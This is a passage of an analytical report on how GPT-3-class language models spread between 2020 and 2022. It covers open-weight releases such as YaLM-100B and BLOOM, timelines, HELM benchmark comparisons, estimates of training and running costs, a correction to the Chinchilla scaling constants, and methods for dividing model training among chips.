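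Yandex said that researchers and developers worldwide needed access to large models, and that the technology might stop improving if companies did not share what they had learned (Silicon Republic, *Russia’s Yandex gives public access to GPT-like large language model*). The release also served Yandex's own interests. The company earned its money from search and other services, so it lost little by giving the model away and could benefit from outsiders' improvements. The release came four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and may have helped Yandex keep some goodwill among foreign developers, although the company did not give that as a reason.

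Training on 300 billion tokens puts YaLM-100B above Cottier's threshold of 10^23 FLOP:

6 × 100 billion × 300 billion = 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP

Yandex certainly had enough hardware for this. Its 800 chips ran for a total of 52,000 chip-days, while BLOOM used 45,000 on the same type of chip. But BLOOM's training took more than twice as much computation, so Yandex seems to have used its chips much less efficiently.

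YaLM-100B was therefore a GPT-3-class model. The file history of Yandex's *yalm-100b* (2022) shows that the weights were on Hugging Face by 26 June, 16 days before BLOOM's release. That makes it the first such model that anyone could download and use commercially. Cottier named YaLM as a possible exception to the view that no such weights were widely available before July 2022, but guessed that a model with only 100 billion parameters would not perform as well as GPT-3. That may be right, but Cottier's threshold depends on compute. The 66-billion-parameter version of OPT, which Meta licensed only for research, also passes the threshold and may have come out around the same time.

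### Running a downloaded model

BLOOM's weights take up 329 gigabytes. InfoQ (2022) reported that, when the model came out, Wolf said running it at full speed took eight A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or sixteen with 40 gigabytes each. Few individuals owned a server like that, but they could rent one from a cloud company for about $10 an hour.

YaLM-100B needed about half as much. In *YaLM 100B*, Yandex tells users to set aside 200 gigabytes of disk space and says it tested the model on four 80-gigabyte A100s and on eight 32-gigabyte V100s.

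People with less hardware could use Accelerate, a software library from Hugging Face. It keeps most of the weights in a computer's ordinary memory or on its disk and moves them to the chip a few layers at a time. This is slow because the model needs all its weights for every new token. Reading BLOOM's weights from a disk at 3 gigabytes a second would take almost two minutes per token.

Another option was to compress the model. By late 2022, software could store each of BLOOM's parameters in one byte instead of two, halving the memory it needed. Yandex's original code for YaLM became outdated, so a developer called BlackSamorez later rewrote it, in *HuYaLM 100B*, to work with Hugging Face's standard software. This made it possible to compress YaLM too.

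In 2022, researchers connected with BigScience introduced Petals, a program that spread the work of running BLOOM over volunteers' computers. Each computer held a few of the model's 70 layers. A user's computer converted the prompt into lists of numbers and sent them to a machine with the first few layers. That machine ran its layers and passed on the results, and so on until the last layer. The user's computer then chose the next token.

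Only about 28 kilobytes per token had to travel between machines, because the weights stayed in place. Petals could produce roughly one token a second on ordinary gaming cards, which was fast enough for a conversation. However, it depended on volunteers staying online, and it was unsuitable for confidential text because strangers' machines processed the text.

From the day of BLOOM's release, people could try it without downloading it by sending it text through Hugging Face's website, which ran the model on Google's chips. If Hugging Face changed its terms, they could run the same model themselves or through another host, unlike OpenAI's customers.

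## The timeline and who gained access

The table lists the main dense language models of 2020–2022 in the order their developers disclosed them. The compute estimates count six operations per parameter per token, and PaLM's is based on 780 billion training tokens.

| Model | Developer and country | Trained | Disclosed | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Access at the end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
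| GPT-3 | OpenAI, US | Before May 2020 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | API |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | – | April 2021 | 207 billion | 5 × 10^22 | None to the largest version |
| LaMDA | Google, US | – | May 2021 | 137 billion | 1.4–3.5 × 10^23 | Narrow demonstrations in an app |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | – | May 2021 | 82 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 | API planned on Naver's platform |
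| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | About June 2021 (Cottier's estimate) | August 2021 | 178 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | API |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | – | October 2021 | 245 billion | 2.7 × 10^23 | API, by application |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia, US | – | October 2021 | 530 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | None for the public |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | November–December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 billion | 5 × 10^23 | None |
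| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | Unfinished when disclosed | December 2021 | 260 billion | Unclear | Baidu's platform |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, international | Finished January 2022 | February 2022 | 20 billion | 5.7 × 10^22 | Open weights |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, UK | – | March 2022 | 70 billion | 5.9 × 10^23 | None |
| PaLM | Google, US | – | April 2022 | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | None |
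| OPT-175B | Meta, US | November 2021–January 2022 | May 2022 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | Gated download |
| OPT-66B | Meta, US | – | May 2022 | 66 billion | 1.2 × 10^23, if trained on 300 billion tokens | Open weights, research only |
| YaLM-100B | Yandex, Russia | – | June 2022 | 100 billion | 1.8 × 10^23 | Open weights |
| BLOOM | BigScience, France and others | March–July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | Open weights, some uses banned |
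| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, China | May–July 2022 | August 2022 | 130 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | Gated download |

### A quiet year, then a rush

For eleven months after the GPT-3 paper, no other developer disclosed a dense language model of similar size. Huawei, Google and Naver then announced theirs within about a month of one another, and five more models followed by the end of 2021. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) plotted announcements of dense models with 100 billion to 530 billion parameters and found the same sudden increase. They took it as a sign that developers had strong commercial reasons to build such models and wanted the prestige of announcing them.

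The timeline slightly overstates the number of rivals to GPT-3. It includes PanGu-α, which had too little training to match GPT-3. It also counts LaMDA and FLAN separately, though Google made FLAN by fine-tuning LaMDA's base model.

Developers were already working on large models during the quiet year. DeepMind trained Gopher, and Naver said it had introduced supercomputers in October 2020. A timeline based on announcements misses this work and makes the developers who waited longest to go public look slower than they were. DeepMind took a year to disclose Gopher, while Meta released OPT-175B four months after training ended and BigScience released BLOOM after six days.

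Downloading was the last form of access to arrive. Between May and August 2022, Meta, Yandex, BigScience and Tsinghua each offered the weights of a model with at least 100 billion parameters, though developers had to apply for access to two of them.

### Four different delays

How long it took others to catch up with GPT-3 depends on what counts as catching up.

| Milestone | First model to reach it | Date | Months after the GPT-3 paper |
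|---|---|---|---|
| Another developer has a better model | Gopher | December 2020 | 7 |
| Another developer announces a comparable model | HyperCLOVA | May 2021 | 12 |
| A developer announces a replication of GPT-3 | OPT-175B | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can download a GPT-3-class model | YaLM-100B | June 2022 | 25 |

The first of the four delays is relevant to how long OpenAI stayed ahead of the best rival laboratory, and the last to how soon spammers could run their own copy. All four delays start from the publication of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI had finished the model before then, so its real lead was somewhat longer.

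The 12-month figure is the least certain. In May 2021 Naver announced a version of HyperCLOVA with 204 billion parameters, but its later paper described nothing larger than 82 billion. One database puts the training compute of the 204-billion-parameter version at 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, without citing a source. If the model had gone once through all of Naver's text, the total would have been more than ten times higher:

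6 × 204 billion × 560 billion ≈ 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Cottier gave only a 50 per cent chance that this version was at least as powerful as GPT-3. Google presented LaMDA in the same month but did not publish the technical details until January 2022. Jurassic-1 Jumbo, released in August 2021, 15 months after GPT-3, was the first rival with published scores close to GPT-3's and the first that customers could use instead.

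The 23-month figure comes with a different doubt, since Cottier later accepted that OPT-175B was probably well short of GPT-3 in practice.

### The forecast of October 2020

On 14 October 2020, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that participants suggested developers "may only have a six- to nine-month advantage" before others could reproduce their results. The workshop's rules kept speakers anonymous, so the report does not reveal who made this forecast or how many people agreed with it.

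Counted from the GPT-3 paper, the forecast period ran from late November 2020 to late February 2021. DeepMind started training Gopher the month after the workshop and finished in December, so the forecast was right about the best-equipped rival. It was too short for everyone else, as Naver's announcement came three months after the period ended and AI21's API six months after. If "reproduce" means copying GPT-3's design and matching its scores, the forecast was far off, because Meta took 23 months and barely managed it.

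The forecast mattered because participants widely agreed, according to Tamkin and colleagues, that the leading developers should use their head start to set norms for those who followed. But OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs did not publish their joint principles until June 2022, 20 months after the workshop. Yandex put YaLM-100B online the same month.

Gokaslan and Cohen published a copy of GPT-2 six months after OpenAI announced the model, and OpenAI released the full weights after nine. Copying GPT-3 took longer. It required more than a hundred times as much compute, and OpenAI did not release smaller versions for others to download, although it had done so with GPT-2.

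GPT-3 may also have been harder to match than other leading AI systems of its time. A reader of Cottier's study pointed out that much smaller organisations had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 far more quickly. One of their systems, Stable Diffusion, took an estimated 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, about a sixth as much as GPT-3.

### Who could build one

Cottier looked for every GPT-3-class model disclosed by 1 September 2022 and found 13, including GPT-3 itself. Cottier was 85 per cent confident that every one involved a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million. No university, volunteer group, very small company or government laboratory seemed to have built one alone.

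The survey left out YaLM-100B and OPT-66B, but Yandex and Meta fit the same description. The evidence for Zhipu is weaker. Cottier could not find information about its finances and inferred that it had enough money because it had paid to train GLM-130B. The survey also covers only models that became public. Cottier thought an intelligence agency might have built one in secret but knew of no case.

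Not all of these companies were large. AI21 Labs had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1, so the model was a major investment for it. Naver had assets of about $13 billion and could train HyperCLOVA for a tiny fraction of that.

Ganguli and colleagues recall that in about 2012 a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its day, on a desktop computer with two graphics chips for a few thousand dollars. Over the following decade, the compute used in the largest AI experiments grew more than 300,000-fold, and universities' share of these experiments fell sharply.

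To measure universities' share of the experiments, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic classified each one mainly by its first author's employer. They counted researchers with both a university and a company post as industry, because such people usually preferred the company's computers. This makes the universities' share look smaller. But the data leave out the models that companies used in their own search engines and recommendation systems. Including them would have increased industry's share. The researchers warn that the data are incomplete.

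In early 2022, the largest free language models had between 6 billion and 20 billion parameters, while industry's largest had hundreds of billions. This gap in size narrowed within months, as researchers gained access to OPT-175B and BLOOM. But the gap between industry and academia in the ability to train such models hardly changed. BLOOM came closest to being an academic project, with its public supercomputer and hundreds of volunteers, but it still relied on Hugging Face's engineers.

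Ganguli and colleagues proposed shared computing facilities for academic and government researchers. They pointed out that training GPT-3 had cost an estimated several million dollars, while physicists had spent $5 billion building the Large Hadron Collider.

### Larger models, less access

Solaiman charted language models from 2018 to 2022 by size and by how openly their developers first released them. Most models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were relatively open, while developers, especially large companies, tended to restrict the more powerful ones. Across all generative AI, including image generators, Google and DeepMind accounted for the most closed systems, and OpenAI most often chose a level of access between closed and open. The most open systems usually came from smaller organisations founded to promote openness, such as EleutherAI.

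The chart is not exhaustive. Most of the largest models came from the largest companies, so readers cannot use the chart to separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of who built it.

Outsiders could not download any of the six models in the master table with more than 200 billion parameters, which gives Solaiman's trend a little support. Among the smaller models, the developer mattered more than size. DeepMind kept the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla to itself, while BigScience gave away BLOOM, which had two and a half times as many parameters.

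### How good the downloadable models were

By late 2022 researchers could download several models of roughly GPT-3's size, but OpenAI had improved its own models in the meantime. The best comparison is *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford project known as HELM, which tested 30 models from 12 organisations on the same prompts, usually with five examples. Before then, results for the average model had been published on only 18 per cent of HELM's 16 main tests, so many models had never been compared directly.

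Liang and colleagues compared every pair of models on each main test. The most accurate was text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, which won more than 90 per cent of its comparisons. Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model came second, and a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic came third. Both of these models were private and were lent for the study.

In HELM, OPT-175B was the most accurate of the models that Liang and colleagues called open, which included models with gated downloads. OPT-175B, GLM-130B and BLOOM all ranked in the top ten, with BLOOM near the bottom of that group. YaLM-100B won fewer than a quarter of its comparisons with other models, perhaps because much of its training text was Russian and HELM tested only English.

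On most of the main tests, the best open model was within 5 percentage points of the best private or API model. The gap was larger on tests of knowledge and tests of finding relevant passages in a collection of documents. The table shows some of the widest gaps, including two from HELM's additional tests of reasoning.

| Test | text-davinci-002 (per cent correct) | Open models (per cent correct) |
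|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | 62.0 | 36.2 at most |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | 35.0 | 16 at most |
| Artificial reasoning problems in plain English | 65.1 | 29.4 (OPT-175B) |

Training on human feedback probably explains much of OpenAI's lead. Anthropic also trained its model this way, and it did nearly as well as Microsoft and Nvidia's model, which was ten times larger. None of the large open models had been trained on human feedback, and OpenAI had not published how it trained text-davinci-002.

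HELM's results also depended on how the researchers asked the questions. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, OPT-175B scored 79.1 per cent when it rated each possible answer separately, but 30.2 per cent, barely better than guessing, when the answers were listed together in a multiple-choice question. The best format varied between models, so giving them all the same prompt did not necessarily treat them equally. Some of the gap between models may therefore come from how well each handles a particular format, although this matters to ordinary users too.

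HELM probably understates the gap between open and private models, because Liang and colleagues could not get access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla and published two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee, 2022), a summary of HELM for a general audience, says that open models had "improved dramatically over the last year" but still trailed the others. In mid-November 2022, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that nobody could yet immediately download a model clearly better than GPT-3. GLM-130B came closest, but its developers screened applicants.

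Open models had a price advantage. HELM ran 422 million tokens through the original Davinci, which cost $8,440, and 610 million through OPT-175B, which took 3,400 GPU-hours on servers with eight A100s each. Renting those servers at about $10 an hour each would have cost about $4,250, making the price per token roughly a third of Davinci's. To save that much, a user needed enough work to keep a server busy and someone who knew how to run the model on it.

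## The cost of computing and the need for expertise

Every GPT-3-class model in Cottier's survey had a well-funded company behind it, probably because training one cost millions of dollars. Developers did not publish their costs, so outsiders have estimated them from the amount of computation, the type of chip and the price of renting the chips. Rethink Priorities published Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 and for OPT-175B, Meta's copy of it. Cottier gave each range in brackets a 90 per cent chance of containing the true cost.

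| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Computing for the whole project | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Time from project start to trained model | 92 days | 78 days |

For the second row, Cottier assumed that a project needs two to five times as much computing as its final run, with three as the best guess. The extra computing is used for small experiments, failed runs and tests. The totals in the table are more than three times the final runs, probably because averaging over lopsided ranges raises the result.

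On these figures, the final run became seven times cheaper in two years. Newer chips explain much of the fall. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which could do at most 125 trillion operations a second and had 32 gigabytes of memory. Meta's A100s could do 312 trillion and came with up to 80 gigabytes. Google's cloud rented out the two chips at similar prices in 2022, so the extra speed alone cut the price of an operation by a factor of 2.5. The extra memory meant that each copy of a model needed fewer chips, which spent less time exchanging data. Free software for splitting a model across chips had also improved since 2020, and Meta could use it.

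Even so, seven is probably too high, because the GPT-3 estimate looks high and the OPT estimate looks low. Training GPT-3 would have taken about 700,000 chip-hours on V100s running at full speed, which comes to $2 million at $2.93 an hour, the price of an A100 in 2022. The bill would reach $12 million at that price only if the chips ran at 17 per cent of their theoretical speed, less than half of what EleutherAI managed. OpenAI may have paid more per hour in 2020, but Epoch AI, the research institute that Cottier later joined, has since estimated that the run cost only about $4 million at cloud prices.

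Meta's logbook prices idle servers at $2,500 an hour, which suggests that OPT-175B cost more than Cottier estimated. At that rate, 33 days of uninterrupted computing would have cost $2 million. The run took 63 days, which comes to $3.8 million, well outside Cottier's range. The $2 million for uninterrupted computing is about half of Epoch AI's $4 million, a drop that the faster chip could explain by itself.

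The comparison also assumes that Meta got the same thing for its money, but OPT-175B was probably worse than GPT-3, as Cottier later acknowledged.

### What a budget could buy

Cottier also asked how much skill a team needed to match GPT-3's training run on a given budget. The answer comes from a simple formula:

Q = (B × U) ÷ (K × D × P)

B is the project's total computing budget, and Q is the size of the final training run in petaFLOP (million billion operations). U is utilisation, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves. K is the overhead, or total computing divided by the computing for the final run. P is the list price of one petaFLOP on a chip running at full speed, and D is the fraction of that price the team pays.

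An A100 at full speed does about 1,123 petaFLOP an hour. At $2.93 an hour, that makes P about $0.0026. GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^8 petaFLOP, so a team that wasted nothing and paid the list price would have spent:

3.14 × 10^8 × $0.0026 ≈ $816,000

A real team wastes a lot but may get a discount. Its budget multiplied by U ÷ (K × D) must be at least $816,000. The table shows Cottier's three examples.

| Budget | Required U ÷ (K × D) | Utilisation (U) | Overhead (K) | Share of list price (D) | Result |
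|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.82 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.83 |
| $3 million | 0.27 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| $10 million | 0.082 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.63 | 0.095 |

A team with $1 million had to keep its chips running at half their theoretical speed and spend no more on experiments than on the final run. It also had to own its chips rather than rent them, and Cottier assumed that owning cost 30 per cent as much as renting. Cottier thought only the leading laboratories could do all this.

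With $10 million, a team could waste far more. It could run the chips at 30 per cent of their top speed, use four-fifths of its computing on trials and failures, and rent from Google at the 37 per cent discount for a one-year commitment. Cottier thought four people could manage that if they had two years' combined experience with models of at least a billion parameters. The $3 million case might suit a start-up with four engineers who had each spent at least a year on such models.

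Cottier's published conclusions are more cautious than these examples. Cottier estimated that only a leading laboratory could manage on a budget of $2 million ($0.5–5 million), and put the small team's budget at $10 million ($3–30 million). Cottier was 70 per cent confident that these estimates were roughly accurate.

The $1 million team gets almost nine times as much out of each dollar as the $10 million team. Better utilisation and lower overhead, which depend on skill, together account for a factor of about four. The other factor of two comes from owning the chips, which takes capital. A talented team without its own cluster could not have trained the model for $1 million.

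The developers' records don't fit neatly with Cottier's ranking of skill. Google was the only developer Cottier knew to have reached 50 per cent utilisation, but BigScience also reached it at best, and Meta and Inspur came close. EleutherAI, a volunteer group, used only half as much computing on tests and other work as on its final run. Its total was therefore 1.5 times the final run, a lower ratio than the one Cottier thought only a top laboratory could achieve. With EleutherAI's utilisation of 38 per cent and a one-year rental discount, a GPT-3-sized run would have cost about $2 million.

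Biderman told Cottier that the group had already trained several smaller models, had little computing power to spare for tests and "probably got a bit lucky". The group could not have counted on the same luck with a model almost nine times larger.

### How much compute GPT-3's performance required

All these budgets assume that a developer repeats GPT-3's training run, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's work on Chinchilla showed that this was a wasteful way to use the compute. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula to the results of their smaller models, which predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

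L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

The first term is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict text exactly. The second is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training. For GPT-3, the formula gives:

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from too little training, so more text would have helped it much more than more parameters.

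Cottier then looked for the cheapest model with the same predicted loss. Compute is about 6 × N × D, so adding 1 per cent to the parameters costs as much as adding 1 per cent to the tokens. At the cheapest point, both must reduce the loss by the same amount, or the developer could save by shifting compute from one to the other. Adding 1 per cent to N cuts the second term by about 0.34 per cent, and adding 1 per cent to D cuts the third by about 0.28 per cent. The condition is therefore:

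0.34 × (second term) = 0.28 × (third term)

The two terms must still add up to 0.312, as they do for GPT-3, so they come to 0.141 and 0.171. Solving for N and D gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. The compute is:

6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP

Cottier estimated that a training run using a third of GPT-3's total compute would cost $290,000 ($120,000–780,000) on a developer's own chips or $960,000 ($380,000–2.6 million) on rented ones. The model would be less than a tenth of GPT-3's size, so it would be easier to train and cheaper to run.

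The result depends on constants that turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed 245 of its results from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five outliers and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

They traced the difference to two mistakes. DeepMind had rounded the exponent for tokens from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the third term about 13 per cent too large at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting software had also stopped before finding the best constants, because the team averaged the errors over all the models instead of adding them up, which made the total small enough to meet the software's stopping condition. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this.

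DeepMind also reported a suspiciously narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the rate at which the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

Repeating Cottier's calculation with each set of constants gives these results:

| Constants | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Saving compared with GPT-3 |
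|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as published | 15 billion | 1.17 trillion | 1.05 × 10^23 | 3.0 times |
| DeepMind's, before rounding | 20 billion | 1.06 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 times |
| Refitted in 2024 | 41 billion | 0.78 trillion | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.6 times |

The refitted constants cut the saving from a factor of three to about 1.6. They should be more reliable, since they give an optimum of 19 tokens per parameter here, close to the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla and that its two other methods supported. Cottier's hypothetical model has 78 tokens per parameter. If costs rise in proportion to compute, Cottier's estimates become about $530,000 on owned chips and $1.75 million on rented ones.

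The correction also weakens Cottier's suggestion that a group like EleutherAI could match GPT-3 by late 2022 if it collected about a trillion tokens. With the refitted constants, a 20-billion-parameter model would need about 2 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on. Training it on EleutherAI's 96 chips would have taken about 11 months.

None of this undermines DeepMind's main advice to increase parameters and tokens together. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) deliberately distorted the parameter counts in DeepMind's analysis and found that the key results held up despite sizable errors. However, some systematic errors could change how the best ratio of tokens to parameters varied with compute.

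A more basic uncertainty is whether models with equal loss are equally capable. The formula describes models trained on DeepMind's text, not OpenAI's, and two models with the same loss can perform differently on particular tasks. Cottier's best evidence was AlexaTM, a 20-billion-parameter model that followed roughly this recipe and beat GPT-3 on some tests, but Cottier had not checked how it did on a wider range of tests.

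### Chips or engineers

Cottier concluded that access to computing was the main obstacle to building a GPT-3-class model and that expertise came second. The cost estimates seem to support this. Rethink Priorities puts salaries for an average project at $1.7 million ($380,000–3.9 million) and computing at 16 times as much (3 to 81 times). Gathering GPT-3's raw text would have cost less than either, about $660,000 ($270,000–1.3 million).

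The salary figure probably understates the cost of expertise, however, because it leaves out benefits and recruitment. In Cottier's example, ten engineers each earning $150,000 a year cost $750,000 for six months, but if they insist on contracts of one or two years, they cost $1.5 million to $3 million, comparable to the cost of OPT-175B's final run. In 2024 Cottier and others at Epoch AI counted employees' shares in the company as well as their pay, and estimated that research staff made up roughly 30 to 50 per cent of the development cost of four models, including GPT-3 and OPT-175B, compared with the 6 per cent implied by the earlier ratio of 16 to 1.

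Cost is also a poor measure of how hard a resource is to get. A company with money could rent chips, at least when there was no shortage, but few people had trained a model of this size. Cottier estimated that about 40 per cent of a team (with a range of 15 to 60 per cent) had to work on infrastructure, such as splitting the training across hundreds of chips and keeping them busy. Turc, the former Google engineer, told Cottier that companies had an advantage over universities in hiring such people. Another researcher said doctoral students had little incentive to do this work.

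A project might need only a few engineers. Stas Bekman, one of BLOOM's main engineers at Hugging Face, told Cottier that the model's engineering group had "probably three" people, while a few dozen worked on its design.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. EleutherAI mainly lacked chips. Huawei stopped training PanGu-α early, but Cottier could not tell whether it had run out of time or money or hit a technical problem it could not fix. Google and DeepMind had the chips and engineers before GPT-3 came out, so a shortage of either does not explain why they had not already built a model like it. These cases also cannot show what stopped the organisations that never tried to build one.

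Whether computing or expertise was the bigger obstacle depended on the developer. Volunteers were short of chips, rich companies with no AI researchers were short of expertise, and universities were short of both. In Cottier's budget formula, a team can make up for inexperience by spending more money.

Expertise can substitute for computing only up to a point, which is the best argument for ranking computing ahead of expertise. Even a perfectly skilled team would have had to pay $816,000 at list price to repeat GPT-3's training run, or about $245,000 on its own chips, on top of the cost of the cluster. Lowering the bill further would have required a better training recipe.

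A start-up like AI21 Labs could afford to train a model at GPT-3's level, but PaLM took eight times as much compute as GPT-3. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research group, argues that only the best-resourced companies can afford the computing and data that large models require. This claim is too strong for models at GPT-3's level but more convincing for models like PaLM.

Governments could have funded university projects, as France partly did for BLOOM. But Cottier estimated only a 10 per cent chance that a Western state agency would give an academic group $10 million or more for a large language model within five years.

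### The cost of running a model

Using a model that someone else had paid to train was much cheaper than training one. Cottier compared two ways of producing 150 million English words, or about 200 million tokens, in late 2022. At Davinci's reduced price in OpenAI's API, that cost $4,000. A user could instead download BLOOM and rent a large enough server for $10 an hour. If the server produced 200 million tokens a day, the same amount of text would cost $240.

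A user would have struggled to achieve that 94 per cent saving. The $10 rate required a three-month commitment, which cost about $22,000. At that price, renting was cheaper than the API only for someone who needed more than about 800 million words in three months.

The assumed speed was also optimistic. When Liang and colleagues tested OPT-175B, a model of almost the same size, they reached only about a sixth of that speed, which would reduce the saving to about two-thirds.

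Cottier estimated that 5,000 people could run BLOOM by themselves, with a range of 100 to 45,000. To get this crude estimate, Cottier scaled the number of computer science graduates in the United States up to the world's population, then assumed that one in a hundred was good enough and that one in a hundred of those knew enough about machine learning. One reader thought the figure was far too low, having got Meta's 120-billion-parameter Galactica running in about five hours for $10 with Hugging Face's software, which handled most of the setup.

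As an example of a larger operation, Rethink Priorities considers a year-long disinformation campaign that produces 1 per cent as much text as Twitter. With BLOOM, the computing would cost about $160,000 ($88,000–260,000), and ten specialists would add $250,000. The estimate assumes that BLOOM's text would be good enough, which Cottier did not test. Computing for a coding assistant used by a million programmers would cost about $2 million a year ($260,000–8.4 million).

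From examples like these, Cottier first concluded that even the largest practical use of a GPT-3-class model would cost only about a fifth as much as developing it. In February 2023, Cottier withdrew that conclusion for the most successful commercial models after reading that large companies used more computing power to run their models than to train them. Google, for instance, had reported that about three-fifths of its machine-learning energy went to running models.

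Training a model was still a bigger barrier for newcomers than running one, because a developer had to pay for nearly all of the training before it had anything to sell. A company running a model could start with one server and add more as customers arrived.

### The forecast of 20 more developers

In 2022 Cottier forecast that about 20 more developers would build GPT-3-class models by August 2024. Cottier started from the roughly ten developers that had already built one. Chinchilla's threefold saving was expected to let ten times as many organisations afford such a model, because far more organisations have a small budget than a large one. Cottier then reduced the resulting estimate of 100 new developers to 20 because many would lack the expertise.

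With the refitted constants, the same reasoning gives a much lower estimate. If a threefold saving multiplies the number of capable organisations by ten, a 1.6-fold saving multiplies it by a little under three. That gives about 28 new developers before the cut for expertise and about six after it.

The original forecast nevertheless seems to have been close, or even too low. In 2024 Epoch AI's catalogue of large models listed 81 trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, from 18 countries. The catalogue counts models rather than developers and includes some that were not dense language models, so it is only a rough check. If each developer had two or three models on the list, there would be about 30 developers, or 20 more than in 2022.

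The newcomers included the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which trained the 40-billion-parameter Falcon on a trillion tokens, and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained a 67-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. By the six-operations rule, these training runs took 2.4 × 10^23 and 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Both used much more compute than Cottier's cheap recipe, so the recipe's savings cannot be the main reason these developers could afford to train their models. Cheaper computing and the rush of investment after ChatGPT probably mattered more.

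Repeating GPT-3's training run has since become even cheaper. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, can do about 990 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 220,000 chip-hours, or $550,000 at an illustrative rental price of $2.50 an hour. A developer who used the refitted Chinchilla recipe instead would need about 135,000 chip-hours, or $340,000, plus the cost of experiments and staff.

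## Shared software, datasets and donated computing

OpenAI published neither GPT-3's weights nor the software that trained it. But Nvidia and Microsoft gave away software that could train similar models, EleutherAI gave away a suitable collection of text, and a few donors lent chips. Other developers could use these to build their own models like GPT-3.

### Dividing a model among chips

Training takes much more memory than running a finished model. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, counted 16 bytes for every parameter. Two hold the parameter itself and two hold the latest calculation of how to change it. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past calculations. A model the size of GPT-3 therefore needs:

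16 × 175 billion = 2.8 trillion bytes, or 2,800 gigabytes

Training GPT-3 would fill the memory of 35 of the largest A100 chips before the model had processed any text. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* that a single V100 would take 288 years to train it, even with unlimited memory.

Developers had three ways to divide the work, and usually combined them. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer. Suppose a layer receives the numbers 1 and 2 and has to calculate:

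1 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 13

1 × 4 + 2 × 6 = 16

One chip can store the weights 3 and 5 and calculate the 13, while another stores 4 and 6 and calculates the 16. If the next step is 13 × 1 + 16 × 2, the first chip calculates 13 and the second calculates 32. They don't need to communicate until they add these results to get 45. The chips must still exchange results four times per layer, twice in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 384 times for GPT-3's 96 layers. Tensor parallelism therefore works best inside a single server, where the connections between chips are fastest.

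Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line. This takes much less communication, but the later chips have nothing to do until the first results reach them. Developers reduce the waiting by cutting each batch of text into small pieces and feeding them in one after another. With p stages and m pieces, the share of time that the chips spend working is:

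m ÷ (m + p − 1)

With 12 stages, the chips would be busy only a twelfth of the time with one piece and 90 per cent of the time with 96 pieces.

Data parallelism trains several copies of the whole model on different text, as EleutherAI did with its twelve servers. This is the simplest method, but each copy must still fit in the memory of the hardware that trains it.

Narayanan and colleagues spread each copy of a GPT-3-sized model over 96 A100s. With eight chips to a server, that takes 12 servers. Each server can hold eight of the 96 layers, and each chip an eighth of every layer on its server. The chip then stores about 29 of the 2,800 gigabytes, which leaves room for the calculations. Four copies take 384 chips:

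8 (tensor) × 12 (pipeline) × 4 (data) = 384

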